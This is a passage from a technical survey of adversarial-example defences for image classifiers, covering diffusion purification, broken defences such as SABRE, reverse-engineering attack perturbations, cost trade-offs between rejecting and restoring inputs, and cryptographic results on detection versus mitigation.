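where δ is the perturbation, C grows with the number of pixel values, and C_s depends on the largest correction that the diffusion model makes. For the CIFAR-10 example, the first term is at most 3.5 and the second is at least 26. The limit is lowest with no noise at all, when it equals the size of the perturbation. The theorem therefore gives a reason to keep t* small, but no guarantee that the purified image is closer to the original than the attacked one was.

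In experiments using AutoAttack with an L∞ budget, DiffPure's robust accuracy exceeded that of the best adversarially trained classifiers in the comparison by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet. Its advantage reached 36 points against types of attack that those classifiers had not seen in training. DiffPure also works with an existing classifier without retraining it.

These claims are hard to test because the attacker needs a gradient through every denoising step, and storing the intermediate results of 100 steps takes about 100 times the memory of one. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and uses the same amount of memory for any number of steps. Their evaluation was stricter than most earlier tests of purifiers, which often used approximate gradients or attackers without access to the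 model.

It may still have been too lenient. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), the usual attack frameworks fail against diffusion purification because the gradient vanishes or explodes over many steps, memory runs out, and the noise differs on every run. The paper designs an attack to work around these obstacles and reports success against diffusion-based defences in several settings. DiffPure's lead of five to eight points over adversarial training is small compared with the drops that better attacks caused in the defences described earlier.

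Later designs guide the diffusion model's denoising. MimicDiffusion, for example, tries to make the process follow the path it would have taken from a clean image. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) notes that researchers had recommended test settings for the original, unguided method but not for guided ones. A guided purifier's reported accuracy is therefore harder to compare with other results. Guiding the process towards the attacked image may also bring back part of the perturbation.

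Random noise helps the defender only if the attacker has few attempts. If an image fools the purified classifier on 20% of runs, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of getting the wrong label at least once.

### SABRE: four versions, four breaks

SABRE, a defence accepted for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, also alters the input before an adversarially trained classifier labels it. Its designers claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) broke the published code and then each of the three revisions that followed.

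The published results already contained impossible figures. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points to a claimed accuracy of over 60% on MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image uniform grey and so limit any classifier to 10%. On a set of spoken commands, the reported accuracy rose from 84% without an attack to 96% under a 20-step PGD attack, so the attack was less effective than leaving the inputs unchanged.

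In all four versions, the gradient misled the attack:

| Version | Fault in the evaluation | Carlini's change | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | BPDA replaced a usable gradient with a worse one | remove BPDA | accuracy 0% |
| Second | new rounding step had a gradient that pointed the wrong way | add BPDA | attack success 100% |
| Third | new rounding step had a gradient of zero | skip rounding while searching | accuracy 0% |
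| Fourth | PGD made the classifier more accurate | reverse the direction of each step | accuracy 4% |

Carlini trained the CIFAR-10 model for the second test himself, because the designers had not yet released theirs. On MNIST, the second version rounded every pixel to black or white and did better: attacks succeeded 21% of the time. But an earlier study had reported 13% for rounding alone, so the other parts of SABRE appear to have added nothing.

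When SABRE's designers called it robust to adaptive attacks, they meant that AutoAttack succeeded no more often than PGD, but nobody had adapted AutoAttack to SABRE. They told Carlini that they intended the defence to withstand only the attacks in their paper. They also compared SABRE with ME-Net, a similar defence that they knew others had broken, but did not try the attack that broke ME-Net on SABRE.

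### Recovering the perturbation

An investigator may want to know how the attacker changed an image, whether or not the system can recover the right label. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, train a denoiser D to estimate the original image from the attacked image x′. Subtracting the estimate gives the perturbation:

estimated original = D(x′), estimated perturbation = x′ − D(x′)

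They judge these estimates in three ways. The first is the average L2 distance between the estimated and true originals. The second is whether the classifier under attack gives the estimated original the same label as the true original, and gives the attack's wrong label when the estimated perturbation is added to the true original. The third compares the regions of the image that contributed most to each label, as mapped by the GradCAM technique. The score is the regions' overlap divided by the total area they cover, so two regions of 100 pixels that share 60 score 60/140, or 43%.

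A restored image can be close to the original in pixel distance and still be misclassified. Suppose the "truck" logit leads "ship" by 3 on the original image, and an attack shifts the gap by 10, so "ship" leads by 7. A denoiser then removes half of the perturbation, which halves the pixel distance to the original. If the shift in the gap also halves, to 5, "ship" still leads by 2.

Gong and colleagues therefore add the labels to the training loss:

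loss = ‖D(x′) − x‖₁ + 0.025 · [ CE(estimated original, original) + CE(estimated attack, attack) ]

Each CE term measures how much a classifier's predictions for the two images differ. The "estimated attack" is the true original plus the estimated perturbation. During training, images are also cropped, padded and combined, and the label terms are computed only where these changes leave the classifier's labels the same. The GradCAM regions serve only as a test, and the loss contains no term for them.

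They trained the denoiser on FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks against five ImageNet networks. On 28,000 new attacked images, they compared it with a denoiser trained on pixels alone and with denoised smoothing, which uses pixels and the original image's label but not the attacked image's label.

| Method | Pixel distance | Original label recovered | Attack label reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
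| Pixels only | 9.32 | 42.8% | 72.0% |
| Denoised smoothing | 19.19 | 86.6% | 72.5% |
| Gong and colleagues | 13.04 | 85.7% | 80.4% |

The denoiser trained on pixels alone came closest to the originals but recovered fewer than half of their labels. The contrast was even sharper on CIFAR-10, where it had a pixel distance of 0.94 and recovered 9.9% of the labels, while Gong and colleagues' denoiser had a distance of 1.52 and recovered 71.8%. Their denoiser's GradCAM regions also overlapped more with the true regions than either alternative's did.

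A method can restore the correct label without recovering the original image or the attack's perturbation. Gong and colleagues ran PGD again on attacked images, towards the true label. With 20 steps and a budget of 20/255, this restored the label 99.8% of the time, but it left the images farther from the originals than the attacked images were, at an average distance of 27.5 compared with 20.6. The resulting estimate of the perturbation reproduced the attack's label in only 4.8% of cases, compared with 97.4% for their denoiser. The method also requires the investigator to know the true label beforehand.

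The next table gives their denoiser's results against attacks that it had not seen in training.

| Attack | Pixel distance | Original label recovered | Attack label reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 8.81 | 94.6% | 88.4% |
| Feature matching | 7.99 | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| Wasserstein (limits how far brightness moves across the image) | 11.66 | 97.5% | 37.5% |
| **Adaptive PGD, 20/255** | **12.24** | **36.3%** | **57.1%** |

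The adaptive attacker knew the denoiser and looked for images that would still be misclassified after denoising. The pixel distance was slightly lower than in the main test, but the share of recovered labels fell from 86% to 36%. The attack's budget of 20/255 is two and a half times the usual 8/255, so the result rules out relying on the denoiser as a defence at that budget but does not show how it would do against smaller adaptive attacks. In the Wasserstein test, the denoiser nearly always restored the label but seldom captured what had caused the error, which is what an investigator needs.

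Gong and colleagues intend the method for diagnosis after an attack, possibly after a detector has flagged the suspicious images. It can also run on every input before the system answers. In a test without an adaptive attacker, denoising every image in an equal mixture of attacked, noisy and clean ImageNet images raised accuracy from 63.1% to 89.1%.

An estimated perturbation can itself work as an attack. Perturbations that the denoiser recovered from attacks on one network fooled four other networks between 77.5% and 90% of the time, so an archive of them needs protection.

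### Identifying the attack algorithm

An investigator who has an estimate of the perturbation can try to identify the algorithm that produced it. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) hope that the threat of being identified will deter attackers, and they say explicitly that they do not aim to defend the model. Their method names the attack and its budget, can run at any time after the attack, and is scored on the share of attacks it names correctly.

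Researchers attacked a ResNet-50 classifier on photographs from ten ImageNet categories. They used FGSM, PGD under L∞, PGD under L2, and Square, which needs no gradient, at four budgets each. Each combination of attack and budget counted as one class, and a universal adversarial patch added a seventeenth. They then trained a second ResNet-50 to tell these attack classes apart.

To estimate the perturbation without the original, they compressed the attacked image with JPEG and subtracted the result:

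fingerprint = x′ − JPEG(x′)

JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of the perturbation and some of the picture itself, so the fingerprint contains both. They also tried compressed sensing, which reconstructs the image from a random sample of its pixels.

| What the network receives | Correct attack and budget |
|---|---|
| True perturbation | 99.4% |
| JPEG fingerprint | 85.1% |
| Compressed-sensing fingerprint | 55.4% |
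| Attacked image | 54.8% |

Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The 99.4% accuracy with the true perturbations shows that these algorithms leave distinct patterns. Accuracy was lower with JPEG fingerprints, at 85.1%, because the original image wasn't available. Small perturbations were the hardest to identify. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four smaller perturbation budgets for the L2 attack, accuracy fell to 72.1% with JPEG fingerprints but was still 97.2% with the true perturbations.

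Nicholson and Emanuele included only successful attacks on an undefended classifier and did not test an attacker who tries to disguise the algorithm. Their network also always outputs one of its 17 classes, so it will mislabel any new attack. Even a correct label identifies only the algorithm and not the attacker, and anyone can download the common attack algorithms.

Gong and colleagues suggest handling an unfamiliar attack by finding the known attack most similar to it. They use a denoiser to estimate the perturbation and the original image, run each known attack on the estimated original, and pass the results through the same denoiser. The best match is the known attack whose estimated perturbation has the highest cosine similarity to that of the unfamiliar attack. In their example, a PGD attack made for AlexNet, a network not included in their library of known attacks, matched a PGD attack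 made for VGG19. VGG19 was the network in the library most like AlexNet, so the match also gave a clue to the model the attacker had used. They present this as an illustration and do not report accuracy over many attacks.

When an attacker sends many queries, a service can in principle infer which wrong label the attacker is aiming for while the attack is still under way. Gong and colleagues credit Ren Pang and colleagues (2020) with the method, which examines the queries themselves.

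### Recovering only the original label

Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, try to recover the original label using only the wrong one. This can work because many attacks tend to produce certain pairs of original and wrong labels. An untargeted attack often pushes an image into the class the classifier had ranked second most likely. For ResNet-50 on photographs of places, this happened in 41% of cases with an untargeted version of FGSM and 66% with DeepFool, an attack that moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary.

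The defender first attacks a set of known images and records where each one ends up. For each wrong label j, the estimated probability that the original label was k is

p_j(k) = ( 1/D + Σ p(k | x) ) / ( 1 + n_j )

D is the number of classes, n_j is the number of attacked images labeled j, and the sum adds the probabilities the classifier gave class k for those images before the attack. Suppose there are ten classes, nine attacked images were labeled "ship", and the classifier's "truck" probabilities for the nine originals add up to 5.9. The estimate for "truck" is then (0.1 + 5.9)/10, or 60%. When the same attack later produces the label "ship", the defender guesses that the original class was the one with the highest estimate.

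The lookup takes almost no time, so it can run before the system answers. It can also run later on a log that contains only labels. Li and colleagues measure how often the guess matches the classifier's original label and, separately, how often it matches the true label. On MNIST, they recovered the original label 40% of the time after untargeted FGSM attacks, compared with 11% by chance. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 classifying 365 types of place.

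| Attack | Guess matches original label | Original label among top five guesses | Attacked output matches true label | Guess matches true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 18.7% | 44.5% | 42.5% | 13.2% |
| Untargeted FGSM | 16.3% | 37.7% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| FGSM towards the least likely label | 6.0% | 18.2% | 0.01% | 5.1% |
| FGSM towards a random label | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

For the first two attacks, replacing the classifier's answer with the guess would make the system less accurate, because the attacked output matched the true label more often than the guess did. The guesses are more useful as a short list for an investigator. The defender also has to know which attack produced the label, since each attack needs its own table of probabilities.

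An attacker can easily remove most of this information. The share of original labels that Li and colleagues recovered fell from 15.8% to 8.3% when they required untargeted FGSM to reach at least 90% confidence on another network, AlexNet. If the attacker chooses the wrong label at random, the method does no better than chance, which is about 0.3% with 364 possible original labels.

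## When rejecting and restoring lead to different results

Detection, reconstruction and reverse engineering can all start from the same attacked image, but they produce different outputs and fail in different ways.

| | Detection | Reconstruction | Reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | a label or ⊥ | always a label | an estimate of the perturbation, the original input or the attack method |
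| Information needed | clean data for the threshold, sometimes examples of attacks | a model of what clean images look like, sometimes attacked images paired with their originals | attacked images paired with their originals, or a library of known attacks |
| Test of success | true- and false-positive rates, or robust accuracy with detection | accuracy on clean and on attacked inputs | closeness to the true perturbation or original, or the share of attacks named correctly |
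| What the attacker must achieve | a wrong label and a score below the threshold | a wrong label that survives the restoration | a perturbation that leads to a wrong estimate |
| What failure looks like | an accepted wrong label, or a refused clean input | a wrong label without any warning | a false account of the attack |

A flag only marks an image as suspicious, so a person or another system still has to work out what the picture shows. A system that restores the image instead gives an answer, but that answer doesn't show whether the restoration removed an attack, did nothing or damaged a clean picture.

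An operator who sees only a correct label can't tell that the input was attacked. The review *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) therefore treats detection as a goal in its own right and criticises work that considers only whether attacked inputs get the right label. A bank whose classifier reads a doctored cheque correctly has avoided one loss, but may still want to know who doctored it.

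An estimated perturbation is evidence about the attacker, and it can be useful even when the attack failed. Gong and colleagues added a perturbation to clean images in steps from 0% to 100%, so some of the altered images didn't fool the classifier. Their denoiser's estimates reproduced the perturbation's effect on the classifier more closely than those of the two denoisers they compared it with. But subtracting a denoised image from its input nearly always leaves a difference, even if the input was clean, so an investigator needs a separate reason to suspect an attack, such as a detector's flag.

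Their denoiser also takes longer to train, about a week on one graphics card compared with three days for the denoiser trained on pixels alone. Each pass through the training data takes 2,098 seconds, and training runs for up to 300 passes. Once trained, the two denoisers take about the same time per image.

### One restorer, used in two ways

A defender can also use a restorer to detect adversarial examples, by labeling the input before and after restoration and rejecting it if the labels differ, as the adaptive denoising detector does. The next table compares this with returning the restored image's label. Every row's input is a picture of a truck.

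| Input | Label before | Label after | Restoring returns | Comparing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, restored well | truck | truck | "truck" | "truck" |
| **Clean, damaged by restoration** | truck | ship | "ship" | ⊥ |
| **Attacked, repaired** | ship | truck | "truck" | ⊥ |
| Attacked, attack survives | ship | ship | "ship" | "ship" |

The results differ only in the bold rows. If the attack survives restoration, both uses of the restorer return the same wrong label, so an attacker who defeats the restorer also defeats this detector.

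Other comparisons can reveal more than comparing labels. Gong and colleagues map the regions that contributed most to the label before and after denoising, and treat a large mismatch as a sign of an attack. In a preliminary test, this worked better with their denoiser than with denoised smoothing. They do not report an attack designed to keep the two maps alike.

A detector can also supply a label for an input it rejects. In Tramèr's construction (see "Why detection is nearly as hard as correct classification"), the system searches near the rejected image for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search can stop at any accepted image, so the system can return the right label without recovering the original image or the perturbation.

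### What refusals and mistakes cost

Whether to reject or restore depends on how harmful a refusal is compared with a wrong answer. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 10,000 inputs, 100 of them attacked, and each wrong answer counts as a loss of 10. Without a defence, the classifier gets every clean input right and every attacked input wrong. The restorer changes the label of 5% of clean inputs and repairs 40% of attacks.

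If the service rejects inputs whose label changes, it rejects 495 clean inputs and 40 attacked ones, and gives 60 wrong answers. If it returns the restored label instead, it rejects no inputs but gives 555 wrong answers, 495 of them on clean inputs.

| Policy | Refusals | Wrong answers | Total if a refusal costs 0.5 | Total if it costs 1 | Total if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
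| Reject | 535 | 60 | 868 | 1,135 | 5,950 |
| Restore | 0 | 555 | 5,550 | 5,550 | 5,550 |

With a refusal cost of 1, rejecting costs about a fifth as much as restoring. The two totals are equal when

535 · r + 600 = 5,550

so restoring becomes cheaper when a refusal costs more than about 9.25, or nearly as much as a wrong answer. The threshold is this high because clean inputs outnumber attacked ones by 99 to 1. Restoring gains 40 right answers in place of refusals, but turns 495 other refusals into mistakes.

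A restorer that damaged fewer clean inputs would change the comparison considerably. If it damaged only 1% of them, while a separate detector still flagged 5% of them and 40% of attacks, restoring would give a total loss of 1,590. This would be lower than the loss from rejecting whenever the loss per refusal was more than about 1.85. When attacks are rare and the two methods stop about the same share of them, the break-even loss per refusal is roughly the loss per wrong answer multiplied by the restorer's error rate on clean inputs and divided by the detector's false-positive rate.

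When a refusal costs 1, the total cost is lowest with no defence. Rejecting lowers the total only if a refusal costs less than about 0.75, or if attacks make up more than about 1.4% of inputs. Restoring lowers it only if attacks exceed 11% of inputs. A service with few attacks may still need a defence, because attackers may send more once they find that attacks work. They also choose which mistakes to cause. If a mistake on an attacked input cost 100 instead of 10, the totals would be 10,000 with no defence, 6,535 with rejection and 10,950 with restoration. Rejecting and restoring would still break even at a refusal cost of 9.25, since 60 attacks get through either way.

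### Attackers who want a refusal

Some attackers would be satisfied with a refusal. They may want to stop a service from working, which in computer security is called denial of service. To force a rejection, an attacker looks for an image x̂ within the perturbation budget with

g(x̂) > τ

where g is the detector's score and τ its threshold. The label doesn't matter, so the attacker has only one condition to meet and can use ordinary gradient descent, without balancing two losses. Against the confidence-calibrated system, a tiny change was enough for nearly every MNIST digit.

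Whether an attacker benefits from a rejection depends on whose input is rejected. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* distinguishes an attacker who is the source of an input from one who intercepts somebody else's input on its way to the classifier. An attacker who submits their own picture usually gains nothing if it is rejected. But an interceptor can use rejection to deny other people an answer, and so can someone who puts a sticker on an object that other people's cameras will photograph.

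An attacker whose inputs are all rejected can still do harm if each rejection creates work. Suppose a person spends two minutes reviewing every rejected image, and an attacker submits 10,000 images a day that the detector is sure to flag. Reviewing them would take 333 hours a day. The operator would have to limit reviews per account or skip some, and could miss real attacks among those skipped. A system that restores flagged inputs avoids the reviews, but the attacker can still make it run the restorer, which takes a lot of compute if the restorer is a diffusion model with many denoising steps.

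An attacker who wants a service to refuse inputs can do more harm when the service tests them in batches, because rejecting a batch also discards the clean inputs in it. USAD, for example, usually flags a batch of 200 images if 20 of them are attacked, and a service that rejected the batch would also block the 180 clean ones.

Robust accuracy with detection doesn't count forced refusals as failures. If an operator does count them, rejecting has no advantage in the measure, and the factor of two in Tramèr's theorem no longer helps the defender.

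If a system restores inputs instead of rejecting them, an attacker can't force it to refuse. But an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service can cause wrong answers instead, and any wrong label is enough. An operator who normally sees 5% of inputs rejected will notice a rise to 50%, while a similar rise in wrong answers may go unnoticed until someone checks them.

### When the system cannot wait

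Rejecting an input does little harm if a person can take over before any action is needed. A radiologist can read a scan that a classifier has rejected, and a bank clerk can read a rejected cheque. A car travelling at speed has to keep steering even when its vision system rejects an image, so the designer needs a fallback, such as slowing down, relying on another sensor or using the last accepted label.

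The false-positive rate matters much more when each flag triggers a fallback. A car camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector would flag about 1,080 clean pictures an hour, and the car can't brake hard for each one. It could wait for ten flags in a row, but at 100 km/h it would travel about nine metres in that third of a second. Waiting also removes fewer false alarms than it would if the errors were independent, because consecutive pictures look alike and a detector that wrongly flags one will often flag the next.

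Restoring gives the car a label without this delay, but the label may be wrong. Reading a stop sign as a speed-limit sign may be worse than having no label. The harm from refusing also depends on the situation. Losing one picture in thirty matters little on an empty road, but losing several in a row near a crossing could be as dangerous as a wrong label. The example above treats every refusal as equally harmful, which is too simple for driving.

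### Restoring only what the detector flags

A system can also combine detection and restoration by restoring only the flagged inputs and classifying the rest unchanged. This needs a detector that relies on something other than whether restoration changes an input's label. If the detector flags exactly the inputs whose labels change, the results are the same as restoring every input.

Suppose a separate detector in the invented example flags 5% of clean inputs and 40% of attacks, and its flags are unrelated to whether restoration succeeds. The restorer then receives 495 clean inputs, of which it damages about 25, and 40 attacked inputs, of which it repairs 16. The total loss is about 1,090, compared with 1,135 for rejecting the flagged inputs at a loss of 1 per refusal and 5,550 for restoring every input. If the restorer repaired all 40 flagged attacks, the total loss would fall to about 850.

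Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, built such a system on the maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic that compares two sets of inputs. MagNet rejects flagged inputs and restores the rest (see "Restoring the input and reverse-engineering the attack"), whereas this system restores flagged inputs and leaves the rest alone. It works in these steps:

1. The defender trains the kernel, which measures the similarity of two images, so that the discrepancy separates clean batches from attacked ones as reliably as possible.
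2. The defender adds random noise to attacked images and trains a denoiser on them. The loss combines the discrepancy between the denoised and the clean images with the classifier's error on the denoised ones.
3. In use, the system compares each batch of 100 inputs with clean images set aside beforehand. If the discrepancy is below a threshold, the classifier labels the batch directly. Otherwise the system denoises the whole batch and then labels it.

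Zhang and colleagues compared it with adversarially trained classifiers and with systems that purify every input, including the diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues and a later one by Lee and Kim. The table gives accuracy in percent and, for adversarial training, shows the most robust model of the same size in the comparison.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 |
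|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.5 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 35.0 |
| Purify everything (Nie) | 90.1 | 46.8 | 71.5 | 38.7 |
| Purify everything (Lee and Kim) | 90.2 | 55.8 | 70.7 | 42.2 |
| **Denoise flagged batches** | **94.2** | **67.5** | **78.6** | **53.9** |

The clean accuracies support the case for detecting first. On CIFAR-10, the two purifiers that alter every image score about four points lower, close to the 5% loss assumed in the invented example. The table also weakens the earlier claims for diffusion purification. Nie and colleagues reported an advantage over adversarial training, but here their method scores more than 16 points below adversarial training on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

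The figures for attacked images are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues designed the adaptive attack on their own system. It took account of the whole defence and ran for 200 steps on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet. The comparison also leaves out stronger recent classifiers. The most robust one in Bunzel's survey does almost as well on clean CIFAR-10 images and nearly eight points better on attacked ones at the same budget, and it doesn't need a batch.

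An attacker can also exploit the batch test without any calculation. When Zhang and colleagues mixed attacked images with clean ones, accuracy on the mixture first fell from over 90% to about 80%, because the detector often classified the whole batch as clean and skipped the denoiser. Once more than 30% of the images were attacked, accuracy declined gradually to about 70%. Overall accuracy can be 80% even when the classifier gets every attacked image wrong. This happens if 15 of 100 images are attacked, the system accepts the batch, and the classifier gets 94% of the clean images right. If an attacker sent one image at a time to a busy service, the service would probably never denoise them.

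Zhang and colleagues explain the system's resistance to adaptive attacks with a theorem about two-class problems:

error on attacked inputs ≤ error on clean inputs + D

D is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the clean and attacked distributions give to any set of images. If an attack raises the error rate from 5% to 95%, D must be at least 0.9, so a successful attack always makes the two distributions differ. They argue that an attacker who reduces the discrepancy to evade the detector therefore makes the attack less harmful. But the detector measures the discrepancy under one particular kernel rather than D, which they concede is hard to estimate from samples. An attacker may be able to reduce the kernel discrepancy while D stays large.

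The system also has to wait for a full batch, since its accuracy on clean images was stable only with about 100 inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest holding inputs in a queue, which takes little time on a busy service but would take 100 minutes on one that received an image a minute. They also propose cleaning a dataset before training, where waiting doesn't matter and throwing away rare images, such as scans of an unusual disease, would be a loss.

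### Cryptographic results on detection and mitigation

A system can also protect its answers without detecting the attack or reconstructing the input. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) calls this mitigation and compares it with detection. In the paper's setting, a defender trains a model f and gives it to the attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs x. The attacker may choose any inputs, without a perturbation budget, but has limited computing time and fewer training examples than the defender. The defender may keep some information secret.

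Both kinds of defence must rarely flag ordinary batches. Apart from a small probability of failure, they also guarantee the following, where γ is the tolerated share of errors:

Detection: f makes at most a share γ of errors on x, or the defender flags x

Mitigation: the defender's own answers y contain at most a share γ of errors, or the defender flags x

For classification, a detector provably exists exactly when a mitigator does, because each can be built from the other. To build a mitigator from a detector, the defender returns the classifier f's answers together with the detector's flag. To build a detector from a mitigator, the defender runs the mitigator and flags the batch if the mitigator does, or if its answers differ from f's on more than a 4γ fraction of the inputs.

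In a batch of 1,000 ordinary inputs with γ = 1%, f and the mitigator very probably make at most 20 errors each, so their answers differ on at most 40 inputs and the new detector does not flag the batch. If an attacker makes f wrong on more than 70 inputs, the answers can differ on 40 or fewer only if the mitigator is wrong on more than 30 without raising a flag, which its guarantee makes very unlikely. The new detector therefore flags the batch. The guarantee is looser, however, with an undetected error rate of up to 7γ and a larger chance of a false alarm.

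This conversion takes about as much time and data as the original defence, whereas Tramèr's classifier needs an impractical search and halves the perturbation budget. But Tramèr's classifier always returns a label, while Gluch and Goldwasser's mitigator may still reject inputs, and one made from a detector rejects every input it flags. So the equivalence doesn't mean that a fast detector can repair attacked images.

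The proof assumes that each input has exactly one right answer, so two accurate models must nearly always agree. But a request for a short poem has many acceptable answers. Two good models will almost never write the same poem, so a detector that flags disagreement would flag nearly every such request.

Gluch and Goldwasser prove that mitigation is possible but detection isn't for some generative tasks. They construct a task whose inputs have difficulty levels. An input at level k carries a cryptographic proof based on k different digital signatures. Nobody can forge these signatures, but the training examples supply them. A valid answer is another valid input at least ⌊√k⌋ levels higher. A model trained on K examples can therefore answer inputs only up to a certain level.

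To find an input that is too hard for the model, the attacker starts with an easy one and feeds each answer back as the next input until the model fails. The difficulty levels start at 1 and pass 10,000 after about 200 rounds. The attacker then encrypts the last input, using a method that lets a model compute on data without decrypting them, and sends it. Half of all ordinary inputs in this task are encrypted the same way, so the defender can't distinguish the hard input from an ordinary one, and flagging it would mean flagging ordinary inputs too.

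The defender can still answer the input correctly. After receiving it, the defender draws more examples, in proportion to √K, and answers with a slightly stronger model built from them, without needing to find out whether f would have failed. For K = 10,000, √K is 100, and an attacker with access to f and few examples of their own can reach only about level 10,100, which the stronger model can handle.

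A trainer could secretly make f better on encrypted inputs than on plain ones, so failure on a plain input wouldn't guarantee failure on the encrypted version. Gluch and Goldwasser therefore use an encryption scheme that gives the parties enough partial access for the attacker to check that f fails. The proof assumes that this scheme, the signatures and the short proofs are secure.

The task is artificial, and the theorem doesn't show that mitigation works better than detection for current image or language models. The mitigator's advantage also depends on the attacker having no access to the stronger model. In this setting the attacker sees only f and sends one batch, which makes it weaker than the fully informed attacker that defeated the detectors described earlier. An attacker who could feed the stronger model's answers back into that model might be able to continue the attack.

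A related result deals with backdoors, secret triggers that a dishonest trainer has planted in a model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it. As Gluch and Goldwasser explain, the method works for linear functions and simple polynomials because their value at one point can be computed from their values at others. Suppose the true function is 3x, but the model returns 100 instead of 15 for the trigger x = 5. The user picks a random number, say 2, asks for the values at 7 and 2, and subtracts 6 from 21 to get 15, without learning that 5 was a trigger. The method requires knowing that the true function has this simple form, and no such formula is known for recognising a truck in a photograph.
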